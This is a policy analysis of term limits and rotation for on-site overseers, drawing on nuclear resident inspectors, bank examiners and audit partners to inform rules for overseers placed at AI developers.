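- A resident whose time runs out in winter or early spring may stay until the summer if the regional administrator agrees. Any other extension needs the approval of the director of the NRC's reactor office.
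- A former resident may normally return to the same plant only after at least four years in other assignments. The regional administrator has to write down the reasons, and weighs, among other things, whether the plant's senior managers have changed since.
- The successor may arrive up to a year before the incumbent leaves.

The rule on returning is unusually well thought out, because a resident's ties are to particular managers, and four years away does little to weaken those ties if all of the managers are still there.

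The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* (2025) does not restrict how many sites a resident may serve at or their total time in the job, provided that their performance stays acceptable. Someone could spend thirty years as a resident at three plants. The limit on time at each site will therefore do little about a resident who has come to identify with the nuclear industry as a whole. In 2025 the NRC's Inspector General also found that the agency's guidance on residents' tours and objectivity was inconsistent.

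### The case against forced moves

The GAO's study, which led the NRC to drop its limit in 1984, is still the fullest account of what rotating resident inspectors might cost. GAO staff interviewed 21 residents between October 1982 and July 1983, along with current and former regional inspectors. They chose people who were available, easy to reach and spread across all five regions, so the sample was not random. They also talked to six electric utilities, an industry safety institute, three citizens' groups and the nuclear regulators of four other countries.

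**Learning the plant.** Residents generally said they needed one to two years to feel comfortable at a site, though estimates ranged from six months to two years. American plants did not follow a standard design, and each utility had its own procedures. If one to two years is right, a resident would spend between a third and two thirds of a three-year tour still learning, but only a tenth to a fifth of a ten-year one. Residents do useful work while they learn, so these shares overstate the loss. The residents who gave the estimates also had a personal stake, because a limit would force them to move.

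Some residents said that after a couple of years, isolated faults they had noted early on began to form patterns, which led them to deeper problems. This benefit of staying is harder to dismiss. A newcomer with good notes might see the same pattern, but only if someone had written down faults that looked trivial at the time. Under the current rules the company, not the resident, tracks minor faults, though residents may include them in a review of trends twice a year. This probably reduces the benefit of a long stay.

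In the year to November 1980, the NRC lost 17% of its reactor operations inspectors, up from 3.5% the year before. Most of those who left were regional inspectors who had been told to move to a plant or expected to be. Four former inspectors told the GAO that they had quit rather than relocate. Replacements needed 18 to 24 months of training, so each departure left the agency short of a trained inspector long after it had filled the job.

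This figure shows what happened when the NRC ordered people out of office jobs they had taken on other terms. Residents who accept a post knowing it will end after five years have already agreed to move, so fewer of them would be likely to resign. The GAO acknowledged that it had no experience of the term limit itself to draw on, because the NRC had never enforced it.

The first residents' departures also weaken the case that a limit would have driven many people out. The NRC posted 32 inspectors to plants in the programme's first year. By 1983 only nine were still at their original sites. Fourteen had moved voluntarily to other jobs in the agency, six had resigned and three had retired. Nearly three quarters had left their sites within about five years without any rule forcing them to, so a five-year limit would have affected only the nine who remained.

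The NRC estimated that an average resident inspector would lose about $7,700 on each relocation, because federal allowances did not cover the full cost of selling one house and buying another. It had already asked Congress for authority to pay more, which would have raised its yearly relocation bill from about $600,000 to between $880,000 and $1.4 million. The General Services Administration and the White House budget office objected to treating one small group of federal employees better than the rest. Congress turned the request down, and without the money the NRC was afraid to enforce its limit on how long inspectors could stay.

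The NRC had not found a significant problem with its inspectors' objectivity, but the GAO called the agency's measures for testing it limited. Supervisors looked for patterns in how an inspector dealt with the company, and one indirect check treated colleagues' silence about an inspector as a good sign. Such methods might expose a resident who kept defending the company in meetings, but would be much less likely to expose one who had stopped looking closely at a system that had never failed. The GAO described a clear lapse in which an inspector accepted free tickets to an entertainment event from a utility employee. That inspector worked from a regional office, so the lapse did not depend on living next to a plant.

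Of the four foreign regulators that the GAO consulted, only Canada's had resident inspectors. It had kept two at each nuclear plant for about 20 years, never required them to move, and said it had not identified any potential cases of lost objectivity. This is some reassurance about open favouritism but weaker evidence about capture, because the regulator was judging its own staff, and a regulator that had gradually come to share the industry's outlook would have given the same answer.

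The GAO concluded that the NRC should encourage moves without requiring them, keep the power to relocate individuals, and check inspectors' objectivity in other ways. Some regional offices already had such checks, including giving each resident a new supervisor every three years, which brings a fresh view of the resident's work without requiring the resident to move. The Inspector General later made a similar proposal in the Southwest Airlines case, to rotate only the supervisory inspectors.

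### How long residents really stayed

Callan's 1997 paper has the best figures on whether the five-year limit made a difference. In November 1997, residents had been at their current site for an average of 1.36 years, and senior residents for 2.13 years. Three and a half years earlier, the averages were 1.79 and 2.33 years.

These figures measure each person's time in post so far, not the length of completed stays. Someone six months into a five-year stay counts as half a year. If posts are always full, people arrive at a steady rate and everyone stays exactly five years, those in post on any given day will have served between zero and five years, with an average of 2.5.

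Real stays vary in length, which raises the average, because a long stay is more likely than a short one to be in progress on the day of the count. With steady arrivals the relation is:

average time so far = (average completed stay ÷ 2) × (1 + c²)

Here c is the standard deviation of completed stays divided by their average. Since c² cannot be negative, the average completed stay can be at most twice the average time so far. That limit is about 2.7 years for residents and 4.3 for senior residents in 1997, and about 3.6 and 4.7 in 1994.

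Arrivals were not steady in 1997. Many people had recently left and their replacements lowered the averages, so the earlier figures may better reflect normal conditions. By either set of figures, most ordinary residents seem to have left well before five years, so the limit can have affected only a minority of them. This is less clear for senior residents. Their 1994 average of 2.33 years is close to the 2.5 expected if they all served the full term, so the limit may have ended quite a few of their stays.

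Callan's figures show that the agency was losing site knowledge mainly through departures. In fiscal 1997 the resident programme lost 39 of its roughly 175 inspectors, or 22.3%, twice the 11% it had lost in fiscal 1994. Twenty-two took other jobs inside the NRC and 17 left the agency, only one of them to retire. Almost no NRC staff applied for the vacancies, so the agency often hired from outside. It sent some trainees to a site within six months of hiring them, and they finished qualifying while working as residents.

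The GAO estimated that residents need one to two years to learn a plant, which means the average resident in 1997 was still learning. Raising the limit from five years to seven could do little about this, because few residents stayed anywhere near five. A minimum stay looks more relevant. The NRC had a minimum of three years at the time, but it only limited managers' ability to move residents, who could still resign.

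Callan nevertheless wrote in 1997 that experience showed the five-year policy had contributed to objectivity. The paper offers no measurement to support this. The NRC had also been satisfied with residents' objectivity in 1983, when it had never forced any of them to move. Both judgements rest on managers' impressions of their own staff.

### Davis-Besse and unfilled posts

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had built up over several years at a plant with resident inspectors, and the NRC set up a task force to find out what it had missed. According to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Demographics*, the task force's recommendations were among the reasons the agency changed the data it reports each year on residents.

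Staffing was a problem well beyond Davis-Besse. In a review of its inspections in 2002, the NRC reported that it had struggled to complete the required minimum of inspections across the country and regional offices had coped by doing less. A policy that had reduced the number of resident inspectors was one of several causes. Staff hours on the oversight programme fell by nearly 10% from the year before.

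Davis-Besse is weak evidence for or against a term limit. A resident who had grown used to signs of a leak could have missed the damage, but so could an overstretched one, or a newcomer who did not know what the plant normally looked like. The case does show that having an inspector on site does not guarantee that anyone will look in the right place. Someone drafting rotation rules for overseers at an AI developer should therefore ask how many overseers the schedule leaves on site, and how many of them know the site well, before asking how many years each may serve.

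The NRC now tracks whether its resident offices are fully staffed. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*, reported that seven offices fell below 90% staffing in 2025, an improvement on previous years. Staffing was therefore already improving when the commissioners approved the ten-year limit, so further improvement over the next few years would not by itself show that the limit had worked.

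### Inspectorates without a limit

Before recommending ten years, the NRC's staff looked at how other federal agencies handle long postings. Three of the comparisons involve people who oversee a site:

- The Department of Energy sets no limit for the representatives it keeps at its nuclear facilities, and most of them stay at one facility for their whole career.
- The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has ten residents at five sites, used to recommend tours of three to five years but did not strictly enforce this. In 2022 it dropped the limit.
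- The Department of Agriculture has more than 6,500 food inspectors in private slaughterhouses and other plants. They have no limit either, but most take another job in the department after about four years.

The staff concluded that none of the agencies was concerned about objectivity. That fairly summarises what the agencies said, but it is weak evidence that long stays are harmless, because the information came largely from interviews with the agencies and from their own documents. The Safety Board had decided that objectivity was "not a concern when weighed against maintaining positions staffed". It judged empty posts to be worse than the risk of capture, which may well be right but does not show that the risk is small.

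The comparison also casts some doubt on the main argument for a longer limit. The Department of Energy has no limit, yet after a series of retirements it could not fill all its posts and had to hire contractors. This suggests that the NRC's recruitment problems have causes that a longer limit will not remove, such as pay, career prospects and the location of the plants.

International safeguards inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency and check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Most of them travel to facilities from Vienna or a regional office instead of living beside one, and the agency organises their work largely by groups of countries. States have a right to refuse an inspector that operators of American plants lack. The agency hires most of its professional staff on fixed-term contracts, which limit how long someone works for the agency but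 not how long they deal with one facility. Its experience is therefore more useful for deciding who gets to choose an overseer than for deciding how long a resident should stay.

### Known costs, unmeasured capture

Four of the five changes to the limit since 1978 lengthened or removed it, and in all four cases the NRC was short of inspectors, money for moving them, or both. Nobody measured capture before and after any of these changes, so the move to ten years does not show that a resident in the ninth year at a site is as independent as one in the third. There is also no evidence that residents became less independent when the limit went up. A drafter who copies the ten-year limit for AI overseers would be adopting a rule that the NRC made to solve a recruitment problem.

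The new limit creates an opportunity to find out, because some residents will now enter an eighth, ninth or tenth year at sites they would once have had to leave. The NRC could compare their findings with those of regional specialists at the same plants, and check whether the gap widens as a resident's tenure grows. Better still, it could count the problems that a resident had been in a position to notice but that came to light later, much as the study of medical device plants compared inspection results with later recalls.

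The comparison would be imperfect, because residents who choose to stay for ten years may differ from those who leave, and serious problems at nuclear plants are rare. The NRC is also changing the inspections. Its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) says that recent and proposed changes cut routine inspection hours by 38%. If long-serving residents report fewer problems in 2028 than their predecessors did in 2024, shorter inspections could be the whole explanation. Comparing residents with different tenures in the same year would avoid some of this difficulty.

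Relocation, the largest drawback of capping stays in the nuclear record, may hardly be a problem at AI developers. Nuclear plants are far apart, so a resident inspector who changes plants usually has to move house, often with a partner and children. Several of the leading AI developers have their main offices in or near San Francisco, so an overseer could move from one to another with little more than a different commute. The strain on families helped push the NRC's limit from three years to ten, but it gives little reason to prefer a long limit at those developers. Site knowledge would still be lost at each change, and overseers who rotate between competitors would take knowledge of trade secrets with them, a problem the NRC's limits were not designed to address.

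## Moving examiners between institutions: the record of bank supervision

An AI overseer's working conditions are much closer to those of an examiner inside a large bank than to those of a nuclear inspector. In both cases, the host is an office full of highly paid specialists, its secrets are valuable to competitors, and some of those competitors are nearby. When GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) came out, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was supervising nine of the 13 firms in the Federal Reserve's programme for the largest institutions. Unlike the NRC, the bank agencies mainly limit how long the examiner in charge can stay.

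### Who works inside the banks

Three federal agencies supervise US banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve, or Fed, supervises the holding companies that own banks and some state-chartered banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises the remaining insured state-chartered banks. A group like JPMorgan Chase has examiners from both the OCC and the Fed.

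In March 2018 the OCC had about 720 examiners for 20 large banks, an average of 36 each, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019). An examiner-in-charge runs the team at each bank, supported by team leads who each cover one kind of risk, such as bad loans or breaches of consumer law. Some teams work in the bank's building and others work from OCC offices. The teams examine particular products or functions throughout the year and meet the bank's managers between examinations. They write to the bank's board about significant faults, and the OCC can issue a public order for the most severe ones.

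The Fed assigns a dedicated team to each of the largest banks and sends other teams to examine a single subject, such as access to cash in a crisis, at many banks at once. The Fed's *LISCC Program Operating Manual* (2025) keeps this division. Each bank therefore sees some unfamiliar examiners, however long its own team has been there. The dedicated team recommends its bank's annual rating, but a committee of senior officials from across the Fed makes the decision. A bank would find it harder to befriend the committee than a team leader, though the committee depends partly on what that leader chooses to tell it.

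### Five years for the person in charge

The OCC requires the examiner-in-charge of a large bank to move to a different bank every five years. Team leads must change position every ten years, but the new position can be at the same bank, so someone could lead the credit team for ten years and then the asset management team for another ten. Ordinary examiners had no limit. In August 2018 the policy covered only 23.2% of staff in the OCC's large bank division, all of them managers, because the rest worked under a collective agreement with their union. OCC officials told GAO they were interested in extending rotation to these staff but had no date for it.

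The Fed's regional Reserve Banks rotate the managers of their large bank teams every five years. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) explains that the FDIC's time limits depend on the size of the bank. These limits apply to examiners-in-charge but not to case managers, who review examination reports and coordinate communication with the bank, though they are not always on site.

GAO wants the FDIC to rotate the case managers for large banks too. Examiners had described informal meetings between case managers and banks that may have been inappropriate, and several had seen managers override their assessments without consulting them. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* reports that the FDIC disagreed with the recommendation and that GAO pressed it again in 2026. A rule for AI developers could easily have the same gap. If a limit applies only to people stationed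 at the host, it will not cover a manager at the sending organisation who edits every report about that host for fifteen years.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, appoints the coordinator of each bank's supervisory team for three to five years. The coordinator generally comes from a different country than the bank. Members of the team may take part in a formal on-site inspection of their bank but may not lead it. These last two rules address problems that a term limit does not, namely ties that predate the assignment and the team's reluctance to find fault with its own earlier work.

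| Agency | Role | Longest stay |
|---|---|---|
| OCC | Examiner-in-charge, large bank | 5 years |
| OCC | Team lead, large bank | 10 years in one position; may then take another at the same bank |
| OCC | Examiners who are not managers | No limit (2018) |
| Federal Reserve | Manager of a large bank team | 5 years |
| FDIC | Examiner-in-charge, large bank | 5 years |
| FDIC | Examiner-in-charge, small bank | Two examinations in a row |
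| FDIC | Case manager, large bank | No limit |
| ECB | Coordinator of a supervisory team | 3 to 5 years |

Both the OCC and the Fed have reorganised parts of their supervision since GAO described these rules. In October 2025 the OCC replaced its examination group with three units for banks of different sizes (OCC 2025). The Fed adopted new operating principles for supervisors in November, but had not yet revised its manuals to match when it began publishing them in December (Federal Reserve 2025). American Banker still gave five years for both agencies in 2026, but it took the figure from GAO's 2024 report, which relies on GAO's earlier work for the OCC. Anyone planning to copy the OCC's rule should check with the agency that it still applies unchanged.

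GAO argues that rotating people in key roles reduces the effect any one employee can have. A leader decides what to examine and which findings to pursue, so a captured leader does more damage than a captured junior examiner. Rotating only the leader also keeps most of the team's knowledge of the institution, as the proposal for Southwest Airlines' inspectors would have done. But it also leaves in place an examiner who has read the same risk reports for twelve years, and a new leader will at first rely on that examiner to explain the bank.

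### Deference at the New York Fed

After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, what its supervisors should learn from it. His 2009 report, based largely on interviews with New York Fed staff, described supervisors who deferred to bankers and were reluctant to contradict their superiors. According to GAO, Beim later told a Senate subcommittee that the New York Fed had suffered from weak regulatory capture. In the academic literature, "weak" means that capture makes regulation less effective without turning it against the public interest.

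One employee told Beim of seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job, which is about as long as METR's first visit to Anthropic. Neither a five-year limit nor a one-year limit could prevent that. Examiners who become deferential so quickly probably learn it from the office they join, through what colleagues praise, what managers dismiss and how people talk about the bank. If so, rotation puts each new examiner into the same culture.

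Beim's interviews are good evidence that deference existed, but weak evidence of how it started. They took place at one institution, just after a disaster that people were trying to explain, and did not compare examiners who had spent a long time at a bank with those who had just arrived.

The best-known account of examiners' deference to banks came from a newcomer, Carmen Segarra. The New York Fed hired Segarra, a lawyer, in October 2011 to examine legal and compliance matters at Goldman Sachs, and dismissed her in May 2012. She had concluded that Goldman lacked a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. Her superiors disagreed and pressed her to change the finding. Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made parts of them public in September 2014. In the recordings, examiners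 prepare to question Goldman about a deal with the Spanish bank Santander that their team's leader considered legal but dubious, then raise it only mildly at the meeting.

The New York Fed rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and said it had fired Segarra because of her performance. Goldman said it did have a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest. A court dismissed Segarra's lawsuit on legal grounds, without deciding who was right about Goldman's policy. The case came up again in 2017, when American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture* covered the reaction to GAO's first report.

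Segarra spent only about seven months at the New York Fed, so her case is weak evidence about long tenure. It is more useful as a warning that the fresh view rotation is supposed to provide can be overruled. A newcomer is the most likely to object to something that everyone else accepts, and also the easiest to overrule. The newcomer may also be wrong, since colleagues who know the bank may have good reasons for being less alarmed. The recordings are not enough to establish whether Segarra or her colleagues were right about Goldman. Someone outside the team could have judged the disagreement if both sides had put their reasons in writing.

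The Fed later built something similar. In 2016 its Inspector General found that employees' willingness to share their views depended on their managers, and that none of the four Reserve Banks supervising the largest firms had a formal way to report a dissenting view. GAO then interviewed about 77 Fed staff and held focus groups with about 81. In the focus groups, several New York examiners and some managers said that a team's leader sets the tone for whether people speak up. This is a reason to rotate leaders even where capture is not a concern, because a team that has stopped speaking up under one leader may start again under the next, though rotation may equally remove a leader who encouraged argument.

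In August 2017 the Federal Reserve introduced a common framework for dissent. Under its *Large Financial Institution (LFI) Supervision Operating Manual* (2022), examiners working on reviews that span several banks record significant disagreements in a memo that tracks each finding through the examination. An examiner who feels ignored can submit a separate form, go to the chairs of the steering group that oversees the review, or raise the matter through an independent channel. An examiner's successor can also use the memo to see which findings the team argued about and then dropped.

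### What turnover cost at JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank

People who argue that changing examiners is dangerous usually cite two well-known failures. Official reviewers blamed turnover for some of what went wrong in both cases, but for less than a short summary would suggest.

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by its Chief Investment Office, the unit that invested the bank's surplus deposits. The Fed's Inspector General reported in October 2014 that supervisors at the New York Fed had seen the risk early. They had planned to review the office in 2008 and again in 2010, and another Fed team had recommended a full examination in 2009, but none of these reviews took place.

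The Inspector General found that a 2011 reorganisation had led to heavy turnover on the JPMorgan team, which lost knowledge of the bank as a result. But he also blamed competing priorities and poor coordination with the OCC, and did not determine whether any of the examinations would have uncovered the failures behind the losses.

Turnover does not explain why the three proposals lapsed, because the people who knew the bank best had let them lapse before the reorganisation. At most, it explains why their successors did not revive the idea in the year or so before the losses. A short list of unfinished work, with reasons, might have prompted them to do so. According to GAO, the New York Fed's president described a reorganisation of its supervision group as a response to Beim's report. If this was the same reorganisation, a reform intended to reduce deference also caused the JPMorgan team to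 lose some of its knowledge of earlier work.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. Its assets had grown from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021, and during 2021 the Fed moved it from its regional bank group to its large bank group and assigned a new team. In an April 2023 review, Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, described the move between groups as a source of delay and called for more continuity when a growing bank changes category. He put most of the blame on the bank's board and managers for failing to manage its risks, on the Fed for relaxing its rules for banks of that size, and on the pressure supervisors felt to gather more evidence before they acted.

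In 2024, GAO pointed to another cause, the Fed's lack of enforceable standards on corporate governance and risk management, which may have delayed stronger action. GAO had already found that Fed and FDIC supervisors identified numerous concerns as early as 2018 at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which both failed in March 2023, but never issued an enforcement action against either.

Lost knowledge does not explain the new team's record at Silicon Valley Bank very well. Earlier supervisors had rated the bank as sound while it was growing. The new team found serious weaknesses in its liquidity management in late 2021, and the Fed lowered its ratings in August 2022, about seven months before it failed. Having to learn about the bank may have slowed the new team, but it was also harsher than its predecessors. The downgrade led to no further action in time, but an examiner with ten years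 at the bank would have faced the same rules and demand for evidence.

The team at JPMorgan changed because of a reorganisation, and the team at Silicon Valley Bank changed because the bank grew. Neither change was a planned rotation, and many people changed at once. A schedule that replaces one person at a time would avoid much of this. It would not help if the sending organisation then reorganised, or if the host grew so fast that the old team no longer had the right skills. The second problem could arise at AI developers, which have been growing very fast.

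### State and federal examiners at the same banks

*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, is the best-designed study of what happens when a different agency takes over. State and federal examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks, on a timetable fixed in advance, so neither a worried bank nor a worried agency can choose the examiner. This allowed the economists to compare the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same bank. The ratings run from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and cover capital, loan quality, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market changes.

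Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed the downgrades by upgrading more often. These figures measure how often ratings changed, not the average gap between state and federal ratings. Banks reported worse loans and held more capital under federal examiners. Where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, banks failed more often and were less likely to repay government assistance.

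The link between leniency and bank failures matters because a stricter rating is not necessarily more accurate. If federal examiners had only been harsher about harmless things, state examiners' leniency should not have been associated with more failures. The economists attributed the difference mainly to the weight state examiners gave to the local economy, and partly to the agencies' resources. They found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

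None of this measures individual tenure. When a bank passes from state to federal examiners, the employer, mandate, budget and distance from local politics change along with the person. The federal examiner may also be the same one who came last time. The gap could therefore be just as large if every examiner kept the same banks for a whole career, and it might not shrink if each agency rotated its staff every year. The study supports bringing in a second organisation with different interests, but provides little evidence on how long anyone from the first should stay.

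The benefit also depends on the second organisation reaching its own view. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve told its examiners to rely as far as possible on the state agency's work and conclusions in years when the state leads. This spares banks and examiners much duplicated work, but it also makes an error by the state more likely to go unchallenged until the next federal examination.

A direct test of tenure would compare examiners who had spent different lengths of time at the same bank while working for the same agency and the same manager. The survey of Dutch supervisors does not make this comparison, and neither does the evidence from the New York Fed, JPMorgan, Silicon Valley Bank or the alternating agencies. The agencies have much of the necessary data. The OCC keeps a database of who works on which bank and checks it every quarter. Researchers could combine it with ratings and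 later losses to test whether examiners in their fifth year miss more problems than those in their second.

### When rotation becomes the measure of independence

The OCC uses that database more narrowly. In 2019 GAO found that the agency assessed its own risk of capture by looking only at the tone of its press coverage and whether examiners were rotating on time. On that basis, officials considered the risk "actively managed".

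Rotating examiners on time shows that the OCC is following its rule, but not that the rule works, and rotation covers fewer than a quarter of the large bank staff. The agency had other protections, including several layers of review and an internal appeals process, but it left what they revealed out of its assessment of the risk. A body that sends overseers to AI developers could easily do the same, because it is easier to count departure dates than to measure independence.

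GAO also found that the OCC did not require its teams to record the internal discussions behind important decisions about a bank, or the conversations with the bank that led to those decisions. OCC policy was to delete drafts of key documents. GAO was concerned that nobody could later detect a decision that favoured the bank. These gaps are also a problem when an agency rotates its leaders, because an incoming examiner-in-charge can read what the team concluded but may not be able to tell which concerns it considered and dropped, or what the bank said to change its mind.

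The OCC disagreed with GAO's recommendations to record deliberations and conversations and to keep drafts. It replied that examiners already explain their conclusions in their working papers, that old drafts make important documents harder to find, and that writing up every discussion would take time away from examining banks. The last point is fair, but GAO asked only for records of consequential decisions, and the Fed already required its teams to document the meetings at which they debate findings.

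### Moving examiners out of the bank

The OCC has also tried to create distance between examiners and banks without replacing the examiners. In 2013 it commissioned a review of its supervision by Jonathan Fiechter, a former official of the OCC and the International Monetary Fund, together with regulators from Australia, Canada and Singapore. The reviewers recommended moving examination teams from individual banks to shared OCC offices where feasible. They warned that on-site examiners could grow stale and become too familiar with the bank's middle managers. American Banker's *Examiners in residence should be pulled out of megabanks* reported that Fiechter also argued shared offices would keep supervisors from becoming isolated and make their treatment of different banks more consistent.

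The OCC accepted the idea and planned to move hundreds of examiners off site. In December 2017 Joseph Otting, a former banker in his second week as Comptroller, cancelled the plan as "not practical". American Banker's *New OCC head scraps plan to move big bank examiners off site* reports that Otting pointed to other protections against capture, including regular rotation. PYMNTS's *Otting Reverses Policy And Lets Bank Examiners Stay* attributes the decision to the cost of separate offices. According to BloombergQuint's *Trump Watchdog's Reversal on Bank Oversight Ripped by Democrats*, Senate Democrats including Sherrod Brown and Elizabeth Warren objected that examiners who stayed inside the banks would be more likely to sympathise with the executives they were policing. The OCC's risk officers did not formally analyse how the decision would affect the risk of capture. Fed officials told GAO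 that the Fed was increasingly moving staff off site at the time, partly to make cultural capture less likely.

Rotation was a poor substitute for the cancelled plan to move examiners into a shared office. The rotation rule applied to managers, while the move would also have separated ordinary examiners, who had no limit on how long they could stay, from the bank's staff. Unlike rotation, moving to a shared office leaves an examiner with the same bank, contacts and past judgements, but the examiner works alongside people who examine other banks and can say whether a practice is as normal as the bank claims.

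Examiners who leave a bank's premises also miss things that people would mention in a corridor but never put in an email. At an AI developer, the loss could be larger if some systems or records are only accessible on site. Overseers could keep their access badges and still spend a day or two each week at the sending organisation's office, alongside colleagues who work at other developers. They would have to discuss methods and standards there without revealing one developer's secrets to people who work at its competitors.

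## Rotating the person or the organisation: the record of auditing

The NRC and the bank agencies rotate their staff, but the agency itself stays the same. With private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, a rule could require replacing the organisation as well as the person. The best evidence on that choice comes from company auditing. American law limits how long one person may lead a company's audit, and European law also limits how long one firm may carry it out.

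A listed company hires an outside accounting firm to check its accounts each year. A *lead partner* at the firm runs the audit, and a *review partner* from the same firm checks the main judgements. More junior staff do most of the work. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) found that the median lead partner at a large American firm spent 293 hours a year on a client, about 4.5% of the audit's total hours.

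### What each rule leaves in place

If only the partner changes, the firm keeps its files, methods and most of its team, so the new partner can quickly find out what the firm knows. But the firm also still has an interest in keeping the client. Singer and Zhang (2018), in *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, quote the European Commission's argument that partner rotation is insufficient because a new partner would be under pressure to retain a long-standing client.

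When a company changes audit firms, nobody on the new team has an earlier opinion to defend, and the outgoing firm can no longer win another year's work by being lenient. But the new firm has to learn the company almost from scratch. It also has years of fees ahead of it, so rotation limits how long a firm has a financial stake in a client but doesn't remove that stake.

| Rule | Who must change | Longest stay | Time away before returning |
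|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Lead and review partners | 5 years | 5 years |
| European Union | Key audit partners | 7 years | 3 years |
| European Union | Audit firm | 10 years, which national law may shorten or extend | 4 years |
| International ethics code for accountants | Lead partner | 7 years | 5 years |

The rules in the table cover listed companies and, in Europe and under the ethics code, some others such as banks and insurers. An EU country may let an audit firm stay ten years longer if the company invites competing bids, or 14 years longer, for a maximum of 24, if the company appoints two firms to audit it jointly.

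The American limit on how long a partner could lead a client's audit used to be seven years, followed by two years away. Congress tightened it in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Many large audit firms supported the aim but asked for a shorter time away. Others warned that a short gap would let a partner stay in contact as the client's "relationship partner" and then return to lead the audit. A bar on return therefore needs to specify what contact is allowed in the meantime.

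The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the limit, has also had to decide when a partner's term begins. PwC (2003) reproduces guidance from SEC staff about a firm that takes on a new client and audits three years of its accounts in one engagement. The staff counted this as one year of the partner's term, because there was no earlier relationship. They distinguished this from the case of a company that goes public after the same firm has audited it for more than three years. It also makes sense to count the length of the relationship when an overseer tested a developer's models remotely before moving in. The Dig's *Auditor independence* describes the SEC's push to relax its rules on auditor independence, so anyone copying the American limits should first check that they still apply.

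### What happens when the partner changes

Carey and Simnett (2006), in *Audit partner tenure and audit quality*, used Australian data from before partner rotation became compulsory and found signs that audits were worse where the partner had served for a long time. But no rule set when these partners left, so clients that kept a partner for many years may have differed from the rest in other ways.

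A compulsory rule is a cleaner test, because the date of departure doesn't depend on how the audit is going. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied such a rule in China, using confidential records of the corrections that auditors required before companies published their accounts. ACCA's *Quality audit* (2018) reports that partners required corrections in 77% of audits in their last year before rotation and new partners in 75% in their first year, compared with 66% in years unaffected by rotation. Corrections that lowered profits were nearly twice as common as those that raised them, and reduced reported profits by 16.2% on average.

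The first-year figure fits with newcomers taking a fresh look. The last-year figure may instead arise because partners are more careful when they know a successor will soon review their work, or more willing to challenge managers they will soon stop dealing with. Either effect depends on partners knowing in advance when they will leave.

These gains did not appear everywhere in China. *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality* (Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu, 2014) followed 273 listed companies between 2004 and 2011. Audit quality improved in the three years after a compulsory change of partner, mainly in provinces where legal institutions were weak and no small group of firms dominated the audit market. It did not improve where legal institutions were more developed or a few large firms had most of the business.

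In the United States, where investors, courts and regulators watch auditors closely, the benefits look smaller. Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017), in *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations*, identified partners from public letters between companies and the SEC, which sometimes name them. After a rotation, companies discovered and announced more *restatements* (corrections to published accounts). But new misstatements were about as common as they were at companies that kept the same partner. The new partners seem to have found errors that their predecessors had missed, but to have been no better at catching new ones.

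*Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States* found no material benefit from partner rotation. Its only statistically significant evidence, which was limited, suggested that accounts were more likely to need correcting later if the audit followed a compulsory rotation, particularly if the audit firm had not been with the client for long. A new partner at such a firm has few colleagues who know the client.

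Gipper, Hail and Leuz conducted the largest American study, with access to internal data from the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Their 2017 version covers 3,333 clients of six large firms between 2008 and 2014, and 3,852 partner changes. CPA Practice Advisor (2020) reports that the published version covers 2,385 compulsory rotations.

Gipper and colleagues compared each client with itself over time on many measures of audit quality, including restatements, warnings about weak internal controls, scores that estimate the likelihood of fraud, and faults that PCAOB inspectors found in the audits. Almost none of these changed with the partner's tenure. The exception was restatement announcements, which were more common in the two years after a rotation, in line with the results from the SEC letters. The published version, *On the Economics of Mandatory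 Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, likewise finds no average decline in quality over a partner's term and little sign that a new partner brings a fresh look.

A footnote in the 2017 version slightly complicates this. It reports that major faults found in the firms' own internal inspections became about 0.8 percentage points more common with each year of tenure, compared with an overall rate of 8.8%. The result is not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.093), and with so many measures, one such result could easily be chance.

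The main finding applies only to stays of up to five years, because American partners may not stay longer. The economists warn that it does not show that five years is the best limit, or justify compulsory rotation. The finding is also compatible with the Australian results, because long-serving partners may have been a problem that a five-year limit now prevents.

Replacing a partner is expensive even when it does not affect quality. In the PCAOB data, audit hours rose and fees fell in the new partner's first year, then hours fell and fees rose over the rest of the term. *Costs of mandatory periodic audit partner rotation* (2017) found that fees rose after a rotation and that companies published their accounts later. That study had to assume that every partner stayed for exactly five years, but 38% of the changes in the PCAOB data came earlier. It also found that these effects recurred at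 each later rotation, which suggests that a firm's files do not fully replace a partner's knowledge.

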